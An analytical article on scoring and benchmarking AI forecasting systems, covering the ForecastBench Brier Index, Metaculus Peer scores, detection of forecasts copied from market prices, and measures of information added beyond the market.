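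Clamping is a crude response to wrong resolutions. If the evaluator records the wrong outcome with probability η, the best forecast for an event with true probability p is the probability that it will be recorded as a yes, η + (1 − 2η)p. The log and Brier scores are both still proper for the recorded outcome, so both reward some caution. But ignoring the errors worsens the expected score far less under the Brier score, by only 0.0009 on the 0.1% event.

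The model probably overstates the problem for extreme forecasts because it makes every answer equally likely to be wrong. Real errors tend to come from ambiguous wording. A resolver might misjudge whether a ceasefire "held", but is unlikely to record a magnitude 9.3 earthquake that never happened.

Even rare errors in resolving questions matter when forecasts are close to the most extreme probabilities a platform allows. Metaculus restricts yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the question resolves yes and worsens it by 2.3 if it resolves no. The move raises the expected score only if the chance of a no resolution is below about 0.4%, so it lowers the expected score if 1% of such questions are resolved wrongly.

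### Whether capping helps bots

Many developers cap their bots' forecasts, and one survey suggests that this improves scores. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026) analysed answers from 39 developers in Metaculus's autumn 2025 bot tournament, including 29 prize winners. Among the winners, capping correlated with score at r = 0.48, the strongest correlation of any habit in the survey. Of the top 15 winners, 47% capped their forecasts, compared with 29% of the lower half, a difference of about three bots.

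That correlation doesn't establish that capping caused the higher scores, because developers who add a cap may also test their programs more carefully. Even if capping did help, wrong resolutions may not be the reason, since a cap also protects a bot from its own mistakes. Some bots, for instance, have treated open questions as already settled and given near-certain answers. And when someone picks the strongest of many correlations, luck has probably inflated it.

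The next survey, for the spring 2026 tournament, found no such link. Metaculus compared 33 features of bots with their average Peer scores, and capping had a correlation of −0.03. The survey covered 41 bots and included developers who had won nothing, so it doesn't directly repeat the autumn one. Both samples are also small, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.14 to 0.72 for autumn and −0.33 to 0.28 for spring. Together, the results are consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one.

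An evaluator can deal with wrong resolutions more directly. Two people can resolve each question independently, and a third can review any question where most entrants gave the recorded answer a probability below, say, 5%. The evaluator can also announce one cap for all entrants, so that nobody gains an advantage merely by discovering that cautious forecasts score better.

### Why the Brier Index is not proper

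Converting a proper score to an easier-to-read scale can make it improper. ForecastBench's Brier Index, for example, is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. On a single question, the square root cancels the square, so the index falls linearly with the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected index of 58%, while a forecast of 100% has an expected index of 70%.

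| Forecast | Index if yes | Index if no | Expected index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70% | 70 | 30 | 58 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 66 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 70 |

Suppose a rule awards points equal to the percentage a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely will average 58 points by saying 70% and 70 points by saying 100%, if that belief is right. Metaculus uses the same rule, on a scale from 0 to 1, as its example of how not to score forecasts. On whether a fair die will land on six, a forecast of 5% earns 0.80 on average, while the honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72.

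In its original announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute called the index "strictly proper" because converting a Brier score to the index never changes the order of two scores. A reader objected that preserving the order isn't enough. Stretching or shifting a scale evenly keeps a score proper, but the index takes a square root, which stretches the scale unevenly, so the forecast with the best average Brier score may not have the best average index. The institute accepted the correction, removed the claim and published an addendum on 5 March 2026. Sempere and Lawsen point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the rule on Good Judgment Open isn't proper either.

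The Forecasting Research Institute correctly argues in its addendum that the mistake does not affect ForecastBench's rankings, because the benchmark averages the Brier scores and then converts the average.

The order of averaging and converting to an index can change which system wins, though. Suppose one system has a Brier score of 0.16 on dataset questions and 0.06 on market questions, and another has 0.20 and 0.03. The first wins on the average Brier score, 0.110 to 0.115. If ForecastBench converted each half separately and then averaged the two indices, the second would win, 69.0 to 67.8.

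An unchanged ranking also doesn't prove that entrants have no reason to exaggerate. An entrant who wants the highest expected index may submit different forecasts from one who wants the lowest expected Brier score. The institute therefore also tested how the incentive changes with the number of questions, and found that with ten independent questions the best forecast is already very close to the honest one. Calculating the best forecast for several numbers of questions, each with a true chance of 70%, confirms this:

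| Independent questions | Forecast with the highest expected index |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 72.4% |
| 57 | 70.4% |

With ten questions, exaggerating improves the expected index by only about 0.06 points. With 57, the number of resolved market questions behind the superforecasters' score, it makes almost no difference. These figures assume the questions are independent. If 100 questions come in ten groups and all the questions in a group resolve the same way, they count as only ten questions, and the best forecast is 72.4% again. If all 100 depend on a single election, the best forecast is 100%. ForecastBench spreads its questions over many topics and dates, so this distortion is probably negligible there. A small contest about one event should not use the index.

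The uneven scale also changes how fast progress appears to be, and adding more questions doesn't prevent this. Cutting the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.19 adds 1.1 points to the index, while cutting it from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4, so steady improvement in the Brier score looks like acceleration in the index. When the institute switched to the index, its straight-line projection of when AI would match superforecasters moved from March to May 2027, although no forecast had changed.

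### A score that fell while the forecasts stayed the same

In April 2026, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters had a Brier Index of 80.3 on ForecastBench's market questions, compared with 75.8 for the best AI system. By August, according to Dominus, the superforecasters' published score had fallen to 75.6. They had made all their forecasts in July 2024 and changed none of them.

The cause is a number that ForecastBench adds before it calculates the index. An adjusted score, which is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's, can be negative, and a negative number has no square root. The benchmark therefore adds an anchor, the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions:

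Published index = (1 − √(adjusted score + anchor)) × 100%

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Anchor | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Sum | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Market's own index | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The anchor rose by 37% between April and August because the market did worse on the questions that resolved in that period. That lowered everyone's index, including the market's. Dominus inferred the April anchor from the published scores, but the August anchor also matches the average difficulty in the benchmark's own files.

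Rankings on any one day are still fair in this respect because all entrants share the same anchor, but comparisons between dates are not. The best AI system's index rose only from 75.8 in April to 76.6 in August. With August's anchor, April's index would have been about 71.8, so the real improvement was nearly five points. Superforecasters' performance had not changed, but a reader who saw only the published numbers would conclude that it had got worse and that AI had barely improved.

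ForecastBench could prevent this by fixing the anchor on a stated date. As Dominus recommends, it could also publish the adjusted score itself, which doesn't change when other questions resolve.

### What Peer scores depend on

The Peer score compares forecasters with one another, so it needs no anchor. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 90%, 70% and 50%, and it happens. Their log scores are −0.11, −0.36 and −0.69, and their Peer scores are about +42, +4 and −46. The Peer scores on every question add up to zero.

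Peer scores compare forecasters on the same question, which largely removes the effect of its difficulty because a hard question lowers everyone's log score. Baseline scores instead measure forecasts against 50%. The bots in Metaculus's tournament had lower Baseline scores in the last quarter of 2024 than in the quarter before. Metaculus believed that the bots had improved, and attributed the fall to its decision to ask more uncertain questions. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability expects only 12 Baseline points when it is 70%, compared with 71 when it is 95%.

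The drawback of Peer scores is that they depend on who else takes part. If one bot in a field of 173 gives a probability of 0.1% instead of 70% to something that happens, every other bot gains 3.8 points on that question. Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 bots in the spring 2026 tournament, so its choice of models helped determine the average that bots were scored against. The field grew to 274 bots in the summer, according to Wilson. Average scores from different seasons are therefore not directly comparable, even if both are +15.

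A bot's score can also differ between leaderboards in the same season. GreeneiBot2 averaged 18.9 against the other bots, and 20.5 when Metaculus ranked bots and professionals together on the questions they shared. Another bot, manticAI, averaged 16.0 on the first leaderboard and 12.9 on the second. Neither bot had changed its forecasts, but the opponents and the questions were different.

When each forecaster is scored against the others' average log score, new opponents can change the order of the existing forecasters only if some of them skip questions. Suppose A answers 100 questions and B answers 80, and a group of weak bots then joins, lowering the others' average by 0.3 on every question. A's total rises by 30 and B's by 24, so A overtakes B if it was less than 6 points behind.

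| Forecaster | Questions answered | Average Peer score before | Total before | Average Peer score after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | +10 | 1,000 | +40 | **4,000** |
| B | 80 | +15 | **1,200** | +45 | 3,600 |

Every answered question now earns 30 more points, so A gains more than B and overtakes it. A developer whose main bot answers everything could cause this by entering several bad bots. Limiting the number of entries per developer would make that harder, and scoring everyone against a fixed panel of reference bots would prevent it.

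Metaculus similarly combines head-to-head comparisons into a skill score for its leaderboard of AI models. It sets OpenAI's GPT-4o to zero, so the scale doesn't depend on the average entrant. To limit the drift that ageing models cause, Metaculus counts only the forecasts made within a year of each model's first forecast. It therefore has to link later models to GPT-4o through a chain of comparisons.

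## Detecting forecasts copied from market prices

Market prices are usually accurate, so a program that submits them unchanged gets a good score under any proper scoring rule. To learn whether the program can forecast, an evaluator has to find out how much of its score came from the prices.

### How a price reaches a forecast

On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, each market question comes with a market price that is about ten days old when forecasts are due. A program with web access can also look up the current price or read a news article that quotes it. Bastani and colleagues warned that more capable models might start searching for relevant markets without being told to. If a question has been open for years, a model may also have learned an old price from its training data. This could happen with Manifold's question on whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

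Memory is probably the least important source of copied prices. Models on ForecastBench's baseline board have no other way to learn a price, and on market questions they do barely better than answering 50% every time.

### GPT-4.5 and the shown prices

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues noticed that the best model on the market questions was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February, even though several newer models had since taken part. GPT-4.5 was mostly repeating the market prices it was shown. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, 26 of its 122 forecasts were identical to the price, and the median difference was 0.5 percentage points.

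Copying also hid how fast models were improving. The best Brier score on market questions was improving by 0.015 a year on the main leaderboard, but by 0.036 a year among models that did not receive the price.

A high correlation is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because two good forecasters who work independently will both give low probabilities to unlikely events. If a forecast equals the price plus an unrelated difference, then

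correlation = σ ÷ √(σ² + s²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the prices and s is that of the differences. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices near 0 or 100%, so σ might be around 0.35. A forecaster whose differences from the market have a standard deviation of 10 points would then have a correlation of 0.96. GPT-4.5's 0.994 implies about 4 points, which is hard to explain without copying. But correlation also misses some copying, or at least misdescribes it. A program that moves every price halfway towards 50% has a correlation of exactly 1, although none of its forecasts match except at 50%.

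A forecast that matches the market price is strong evidence of copying only when the price is an unusual number. Two people working independently can easily both give a remote event 1%, but they will seldom both give an uncertain one 37%. An evaluator should therefore calculate the match rate separately for prices between, say, 10% and 90%, and compare it with the rate for models that had no access to the price.

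### What copying is worth

ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without it. Dominus, whose code is public, compared 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 such runs. Including the price improved the score in 29 of the 30 runs, by a median of 15.7 points on the Brier Index. Dominus also calculated the copying baseline, the score for submitting the given price unchanged.

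The table gives scores on market questions in August 2026. The last column is each index converted back to a Brier score, minus the market's score on the due date, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Brier score minus the market's |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's models without the price | 51.5 | +0.158 |
| The same models with the shown price | 68.1 | +0.025 |
| Shown price, unchanged (copying baseline) | 70.93 | +0.008 |
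| Price on the due date, unchanged | 72.26 | 0 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | −0.017 |
| Cassi, the highest-ranked named AI system | 76.6 | −0.022 |

The models were given the market price but still scored almost three points worse than if they had copied it. Their deviations from the price worsened their scores about as much as random noise with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points would have.

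The score of 51.5 probably overstates how much other entrants depend on the price, because these models had no news either. A program that searches the news would still have other information without the price.

### The 527 tests

Dominus then tested whether each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions had done better or worse than the market. With that many tests, some entries would appear to beat the market by luck alone, so Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of flagged entries. The corrected tests flagged 442 entries as worse than the market and none as better.

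The adjusted scores used in the test subtract the Brier score of the market price on the due date, which is newer and more accurate than the price entrants saw. Dominus describes the test as a comparison with the price entrants saw, but a program that copied that price exactly would score about 0.008 worse than the due-date price. Given enough questions, it would count among the 442 entries. The result therefore doesn't show that 442 entries did worse than copying the price they saw, or that none did better.

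Dominus gives a simpler comparison with the shown price, though it doesn't account for luck. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored at or below the copying baseline.

Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to a clear win over the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Chance alone would produce about two such results among the 90 or so entries that may have had no edge. Dominus argues that the correction shouldn't apply to these two because other people had named them before the analysis. That argument is fair for the superforecasters, who have been ForecastBench's comparison group since 2024, but weaker for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi in July because it already ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and the August test reused much of the same data.

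Some entries closely match market prices. Dominus counted how many of each entry's forecasts fell within half a percentage point of the market price. Among the top 30 entries, an anonymous one called red-lizard had 67% of its forecasts that close, blue-turtle had 58% and green-plant had 47%. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation with the market price above 0.95, and nine of those were above 0.99.

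A forecast's similarity to a market price doesn't prove that it was copied, as Dominus stresses. Outside developers don't publish their prompts, so nobody else knows what information their programs were given. A forecast close to the price on the due date could have been copied from a live price, or from the shown price if the market had barely moved. It could also be based on the same news the traders read.

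### Why a newer price scores better

On 3,175 resolved market questions, the shown price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the price on the due date had 0.0767. The newer price is better because it reflects ten more days of news. If it is also calibrated, the improvement has a simple formula:

expected Brier score of old price − expected Brier score of new price = average of (new price − old price)²

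The difference of 0.0076 therefore corresponds to a typical price movement of about nine percentage points. A few large changes could account for most of that. If the price for one question in 56 jumped from 30% to 95% and the other prices stayed the same, the difference would still be about 0.0076.

A program that fetches live prices on the due date gets this improvement of 1.3 points on the Brier Index without forecasting anything. That is more than the one-point gap between Cassi and the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues pointed out that this improvement made copying the shown price a poor strategy. Good Judgment suspected in April 2026 that other entrants were already fetching live prices, but offered no direct evidence.

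ForecastBench's time limit does little to prevent teams from copying market prices. Karger and colleagues gave AI teams only 24 hours with the questions to leave less time for gaming the test, and set 1,000 questions to make answering by hand impractical. But a script can fetch a few hundred prices in minutes.

If a model skipped a market question, Karger and colleagues originally copied in the crowd forecast from the due date. They acknowledged that some might find this too generous, but they didn't want entrants to gain an advantage by collecting the prices themselves. Under that rule, leaving a market question blank was better on average than copying the shown price. ForecastBench now fills blanks with 50%.

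### Scoring forecasts against the crowd

ForecastBench also used to directly reward forecasts copied from the market. Until a market question resolved, the benchmark scored each forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. Once the question resolved, the benchmark rescored the forecast against the actual outcome.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 60% and the crowd says 40%.

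| Forecast | Score while the question is open | Expected Brier score once it resolves |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, the true chance | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 40%, copied from the crowd | 0 | 0.28 |

While the question is open, the copied forecast gets a perfect score and the better forecast gets a penalty. Karger and colleagues defended the method by arguing that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as a question nears resolution. That should eventually correct the ranking, but a question about 2030 can stay open for years.

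The results published in 2024 mixed both kinds of score. On the questions that humans also answered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on market questions improved from 0.133 to 0.107 when its prompt included the crowd forecast, with otherwise similar instructions. Its score on dataset questions was 0.138 either way. Some of the improvement may reflect better forecasts, but some may have come from comparing copied forecasts with a crowd forecast that had barely changed.

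ForecastBench appears to have stopped scoring open market questions against the crowd. Slides that Karger and colleagues presented in April 2025 still describe the practice, but in August 2026 Dominus reproduced the superforecasters' published score of 75.6 using only their 57 resolved market questions, out of 90 in their set. The result would probably not have matched if the benchmark had still been scoring the open questions this way.

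Developers can have the same problem when they tune their own programs. In 2025, Wilson built a tool for Metaculus that automatically tests prompts for forecasting bots. It compared the bots' forecasts with the crowd forecast, which Wilson's charts labelled the "perfect predictor", instead of waiting for outcomes. The prompt it found for GPT-4.1 beat the standard prompt by that measure. But in the autumn 2025 tournament, which scored forecasts on outcomes, the tuned prompt averaged 2.76 points a question over about 350 questions, while the standard prompt averaged 4.71.

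*AI Forecasting in 2026* lists several possible reasons, none of them tested. The crowd forecasts may have been out of date, for example, or the tuning questions may have been unlike those in the tournament. Matching people's opinions is also a different task from predicting events.

The gap may also be luck. If scores varied as much from question to question as they did in the spring 2026 tournament, each average has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The bots answered nearly the same questions, so some of that variation cancels out when they are compared, but a gap of 1.95 is still not decisive. In spring 2026, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt came seventh among the 65 bots that Metaculus ran itself, with an average of 6.84. A gain measured against the crowd may not carry over to real outcomes, but this evidence isn't enough to conclude that tuning to the crowd makes a bot worse.

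### When using the price is legitimate

In July 2026, Good Judgment complained that the question of whether the top systems forecast independently or merely aggregate market prices "remains entirely unexplored". The Forecasting Research Institute had not mentioned copying when it announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Dominus's analysis, published a month later, measured how closely the systems' forecasts resembled market prices but could not establish the cause.

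Good Judgment also cited a backtest in which, by its account, the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The test had controls to stop the AI from using later information. The AI did about as well as the market. In its reasoning for the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and before the September 2025 meeting it had named two of them, CME FedWatch and Polymarket. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet recognise when the market was wrong.

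That reasoning is better evidence of how the system worked than any correlation, although a model's stated reasons don't always match what determined its answer. The test is weaker evidence about forecasting skill, because the Federal Reserve normally makes eight rate decisions a year, so there were only about 14 to compare, and most are fairly predictable a week ahead. Good Judgment's main example is September 2025, when superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, the market was in the low 90s and the AI briefly fell below 90%. A 93% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of only 0.005, so the superforecasters gained very little by being certain.

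Superforecasters have a longer record on rate decisions. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports an earlier Financial Times finding that they were 30% more accurate on average than futures markets in 2024 and 2025, so beating the market on these decisions seems possible. But Good Judgment sells these forecasts and chose which articles to highlight.

The superforecasters on ForecastBench also had market prices, which according to Dominus came with all 90 of their market questions. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Another moved their forecast towards that of a more confident crowd. If reading the price disqualifies an AI forecast, it should disqualify these human forecasts too.

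Someone who needs the best available probability would want a forecaster to use the market price. ForecastBench's main leaderboard aims to find the most accurate systems, whatever information they use. A program that starts from the price and improves it on a few questions is useful. Its score becomes misleading when people cite it as evidence of how the program would do without a price. Alexander notes that prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions. A company asking whether its own supplier will go bankrupt will usually find no market to copy.

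### Comparing the checks

Small random changes easily defeat a search for identical forecasts. If a program adds noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s to each price, its expected Brier score rises by s². With noise of 0.03, or three percentage points, the cost is 0.0009. Only about 13% of the program's forecasts would still be within half a point of the price, compared with about half of GPT-4.5's. (Some noisy forecasts would fall below 0 or above 100%. Cutting them off at the limits makes the cost slightly lower.)

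Adding noise is a less effective way to evade a correlation test. If the prices have a standard deviation of 0.35, the noisy copies still have a correlation of 0.996 with them. Reducing that to 0.95 would take noise of about 11.5 points and worsen the score by 0.013, which is more than a program gains by fetching live prices. But an honest, skilled forecaster's predictions can also have a correlation of 0.95 with prices, so an evaluator can't use that figure to disqualify anyone.

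| Check | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical forecasts | Copying without any changes | A little noise hides it |
| Correlation with the price | Close resemblance, even with noise | Good independent forecasts also resemble the price |
| Paired runs with and without the price | How much the price changes a program's forecasts | The evaluator must control what the program sees |
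| Hidden crowd forecasts | Accuracy without help from that crowd | Other platforms may show similar forecasts |
| Questions with no market | Accuracy where there is no price to copy | A related market may exist |
| Published copying baseline | Whether an entry scores better than copying would | It doesn't show how an entry made its forecasts |

Running the same model on the same questions with and without the market price gives the best evidence of whether the price influences its forecasts. An evaluator who controls the prompt could also change the price in some unscored runs. If raising it from 30% to 50% moves the forecast from 31% to 50%, the model is mostly copying. Neither method works if the model can look up the real price, so the evaluator would have to block market sites and news articles that quote their prices. ForecastBench can run these paired tests on its own models but has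 none for outside entries.

In spring 2026, Metaculus hid its professional forecasters' predictions from the bots, so the bots couldn't copy them. The best bots as a team still came within 1.25 points per question of the professionals. Some bots may have found prices for similar questions elsewhere, which hiding one crowd's forecasts doesn't prevent. Metaculus has also considered excluding forecasts close to the crowd's from its accuracy measures. That would penalise forecasters who honestly agree with the crowd, and copiers could avoid it by adding noise to their forecasts.

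Evaluators can remove the most obvious source of copied forecasts by using questions that have no market, for example by generating new ones, as Bosse and colleagues did. A program could still use prices from a related market. The price on whether a ceasefire will hold until June, for instance, is strong evidence of whether it will hold until May. Evaluators can search the main platforms for similar questions before using a new one, then publish separate results for the questions without a close match.

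Entrants can't evade the copying baseline by disguising copies, because noise only worsens their scores. Dominus recommends drawing the baseline on the leaderboard and recalculating it as more questions resolve. The leaderboard should also show the score for the due-date price, which was 72.26, because some entrants can fetch live prices. A program that copied the due-date prices and added three points of noise would have an expected index of about 72.1, above the copying baseline of 70.93. In August 2026, 35 of the 273 entries fell between the two lines or exactly on the upper one, and 34 scored above both.

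## Measuring what a forecaster adds to the market price

An entry that scores just above the copying baseline may still give its users almost no information beyond the market price. The obvious way to measure what it adds is to subtract the market's score from its own.

### Subtracting the market's score

A forecaster's edge on a question is ForecastBench's adjusted score with the sign reversed, so a positive edge means that the forecaster beat the price. Ranking by average edge sounds like ranking by skill beyond the market. But if everyone answers the same questions, it gives the same order as the plain Brier score:

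average edge = market's average Brier score − forecaster's average Brier score

The market's average score is the same for every forecaster, so comparing against it shifts all their scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. For example, if the market gives 90% to an event that happens and 40% to one that doesn't, its average Brier score is 0.085.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average Brier score | Edge on each question | Average edge |
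|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 30% | 0.050 | 0, +0.07 | +0.035 |
| B | 70%, 20% | 0.065 | −0.08, +0.12 | +0.020 |

A leads B by 0.015 on both measures. If the market price had been 50% both times, the average edges would be 0.200 and 0.185, and A would still lead by 0.015.

The two rankings can differ only because forecasters answer different questions. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a June 2026 preprint from the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, shows that the two-way difficulty adjustment makes the rankings agree again.

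The subtraction does provide a meaningful zero. In ForecastBench's July 2024 round, the best of 130 model set-ups had a Brier score of 0.100, which looks good on its own, but the market price scored 0.069, so all 130 had a negative edge. The best set-up, a version of GPT-4o, had the market price in its prompt, as did 14 of the top 15.

### Testing whether the forecast improves on the price

A better test is whether the forecast helps someone who already knows the price. Vaticinus fitted two statistical models to the outcomes, one using only the price and the other using the price and the forecast:

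log-odds of yes = a + b × log-odds of price

log-odds of yes = a + b × log-odds of price + c × log-odds of forecast

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The fitted values of a, b and c are the ones that make the recorded outcomes most likely. The incremental information is how much the average log score rises when the model uses the forecast as well as the price. A program that copies the price adds nothing, and neither does one that halves the log-odds of every price, because b already scales those log-odds.

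The unit is the nat, the unit of the log score when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If every market price is 50%, a forecaster who can sort the questions into groups with a 52% and a 48% chance of resolving yes adds about 0.001 nats per question. Sorting them into 71% and 29% groups adds about 0.09 nats per question.

Even random numbers would slightly improve the fit to past outcomes. If a forecast contains no new information, the average false gain is 1 ÷ (2N), where N is the number of questions. That is 0.002 nats for 250 questions and 0.01 nats for 50, so Vaticinus subtracted 1 ÷ (2N) from every result.

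| Forecasters | Rounds | Nats per question before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's runs of frontier models | 25 | 0.0046 | 0.0012 |
| Outside systems, many with research tools | 13 | – | 0.0040 |
| Individual superforecasters | 1 | 0.109 | 0.091 |
| Median of the superforecasters | 1 | 0.126 | 0.117 |

The correction removes about three-quarters of the models' gain but only a sixth of the individual superforecasters'. Two checks support the low figure for models. Fitting the equations on half the questions and scoring them on the other half gave −0.001 nats for the 2024 round. Including the price in a model's prompt improved its Brier score, as in Dominus's paired runs, but its incremental information stayed close to zero, so a model can't raise its result on this measure by copying the price as it can with the Brier score.

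The superforecasters' figure is much less certain because it comes from 23 people and 56 questions in a single round. On those same questions, they beat the models by 0.087 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.177. The preprint's ratio of 75 to 1 between humans and models means little because the smaller number is so close to zero.

The price used for comparison may also have favoured the humans. It had a Brier score of 0.131 on the 56 questions, while the due-date price in Dominus's analysis scored 0.100 on almost the same set. Vaticinus probably used the shown price, which is older. If so, some of the superforecasters' 0.09-nat gain may come from news that arrived after that price was recorded.

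A program can exploit an old price in the same way. For calibrated forecasts, improving the Brier score by g adds at least 2g nats. The due-date price has a Brier score 0.0076 better than the shown price, so a script that fetches live prices would appear to add at least 0.015 nats without forecasting anything. That is more than the 0.0040 nats measured for outside systems, some of which search the live web. Their result falls to about zero without the best round. An evaluator should use the last price available before each forecast.

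Evaluators must also fix the set of questions, because entrants who can choose their questions will answer only those where the market price looks wrong. Since the fitting step rescales the forecasts, an overconfident forecaster can score well on incremental information while giving probabilities that nobody should use unadjusted. The measure should therefore be reported alongside the Brier score. It is also too noisy to rank individual entrants.

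### Whether the result covers the best systems

Vaticinus concluded that larger and newer models had added no more information over two years. The data support this conclusion for the models in ForecastBench's own runs, but those runs are a poor sample of the best AI forecasters of late 2026.

The last round in the data is from 24 May 2026, and the newest models that the preprint lists are from the GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 generations. It doesn't list Claude Fable 5, which slightly beat market prices in a July study by Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* The recent rounds are also small, with roughly 40 to 100 resolved market questions each. At 50 questions the correction is 0.01 nats, eight times the average being estimated. True incremental information can't be negative, so the estimate of −0.0024 nats for models released in 2026 mostly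 reflects noise.

Many of the runs also gave the model no news. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested how well models forecast from the question alone, using 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On events after the models' training, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always answering the base rate. Newer versions were no better than older ones. The paper didn't compare the forecasts with market prices, but traders who read the news are unlikely to learn much from a model that can't. The flat trend may therefore reflect the information the models were given more than how well they reason.

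The preprint includes outside systems, but it averages them. An average near zero can hide a few good ones, such as Cassi, which had a better Brier score than the market in August 2026.

### Combining a forecast with the price

The AIA Forecaster, which searches the news, gave a more encouraging result. It lost to the price on MarketLiquid, the set of heavily traded markets, but Alur and colleagues found that a weighted average of the two had a better Brier score than either alone. The best average gave the forecast 33% of the weight (95% confidence interval 12% to 47%) and scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the price and 0.126 for the forecast.

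A worse forecast can improve a better one because their errors partly cancel. If the forecast has weight w, then

combined Brier score = w × forecast's score + (1 − w) × price's score − w(1 − w)D

where D is the average squared difference between forecast and price. The published scores and weights imply a D of about 0.045, so the system and the market typically disagreed by about 21 percentage points. A forecast earns some weight whenever D is larger than its deficit against the price. If the price is calibrated, random noise raises the deficit by exactly D and earns nothing.

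If the price is not calibrated, a useless forecast can receive weight when combined with it. Suppose prices are always 20% or 80%, but the events happen 30% and 70% of the time. The best combination then gives a third of the weight to a program that answers 50% to every question, because this moves the prices to 30% and 70%. There is no evidence that this happened on MarketLiquid, but an evaluator can rule it out by recalibrating the price first, as in the equations for incremental information.

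On ForecastBench's easier market questions, the weights were reversed, with 87% on the forecast. The combination scored 0.079, slightly worse than the forecast alone at 0.075, so adding the price did not reliably improve the forecast.

This result and the 0.001 nats from Vaticinus can both be true. Giving the system a third of the weight improved the Brier score by only 0.005, or about 0.01 nats if the combination is calibrated. That is several times the average for ForecastBench's models and about a ninth of the superforecasters' figure. The forecasters were also very different. Alur and colleagues ran a small live test of their system with and without search, blocking the major prediction-market sites. Its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

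Leaked information might have helped the system on MarketLiquid. That was a backtest, so anything leaked from after the forecast date would look like information the market price lacked. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained leaks. On ForecastBench, their harshest correction for leaks worsened the score by only 0.0007, so leaks probably don't explain the whole gain. But the interval around the 33% is too narrow, because each market appears five times.

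A second example comes from "mention markets", where people bet on whether somebody will say a particular word. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports that, in a test also run on past data, mixing the market's probability with a language model's forecast improved predictions, mainly where the market price didn't strongly favor either outcome.

### Betting on the forecasts

Traders have a simpler test, which is whether the forecasts make money. Prophet Arena simulates this by betting one dollar in each market. If a model gives yes a probability p, the simulation buys yes when p divided by the price of yes is at least (1 − p) divided by the price of no, and otherwise buys no. A dollar spent on contracts at 25 cents each returns four dollars if the bet wins. Yang and colleagues reported results from this simulation for five models.

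| Forecaster | Brier score | Average return on $1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.899 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |

All of them lost money, and their ranking differs between the columns. Most of the gaps in returns are within the margin of error, which runs from 4 to 10 cents. The market's own return is also an odd baseline. A forecaster who agrees with the price has no reason to prefer either side, and the published rule settles ties by buying yes, so that forecaster would buy yes in every market, even on teams with almost no chance of winning a championship. Another forecaster could beat that return and still lose money.

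*How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* (Li, 2025) explains one way a model can have a better Brier score than another but make less money. Suppose one model is much better at forecasting sport and the other is slightly better at forecasting finance. The sports specialist has the better Brier score, but if the market already prices sport well and finance badly, the finance specialist makes more money.

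Bet size also matters. The hypothetical forecaster below is far more accurate than the market overall but loses money when every bet is one dollar.

| | Uncertain event | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 50% | 2% |
| Forecast | 70% | 4% |
| True chance | 70% | 1% |
| Expected edge (Brier) | +0.04 | −0.0008 |
| Expected return on $1 | $1.40 | $0.50 |

The average edge is about +0.02, but the average dollar bet returns only 95 cents. An error of three percentage points hardly changes the Brier score, but it costs half the stake when contracts are priced at 2 cents.

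### When accuracy turns into profit

Gu and colleagues, one of whom works for the exchange Kalshi, worked out how to size bets so that accuracy pays. For the Brier score, the trader buys 2 × (forecast − price) contracts, on yes if the difference is positive and on no if it is negative. The profit on each question is then

profit = edge + (forecast − price)² − trading costs

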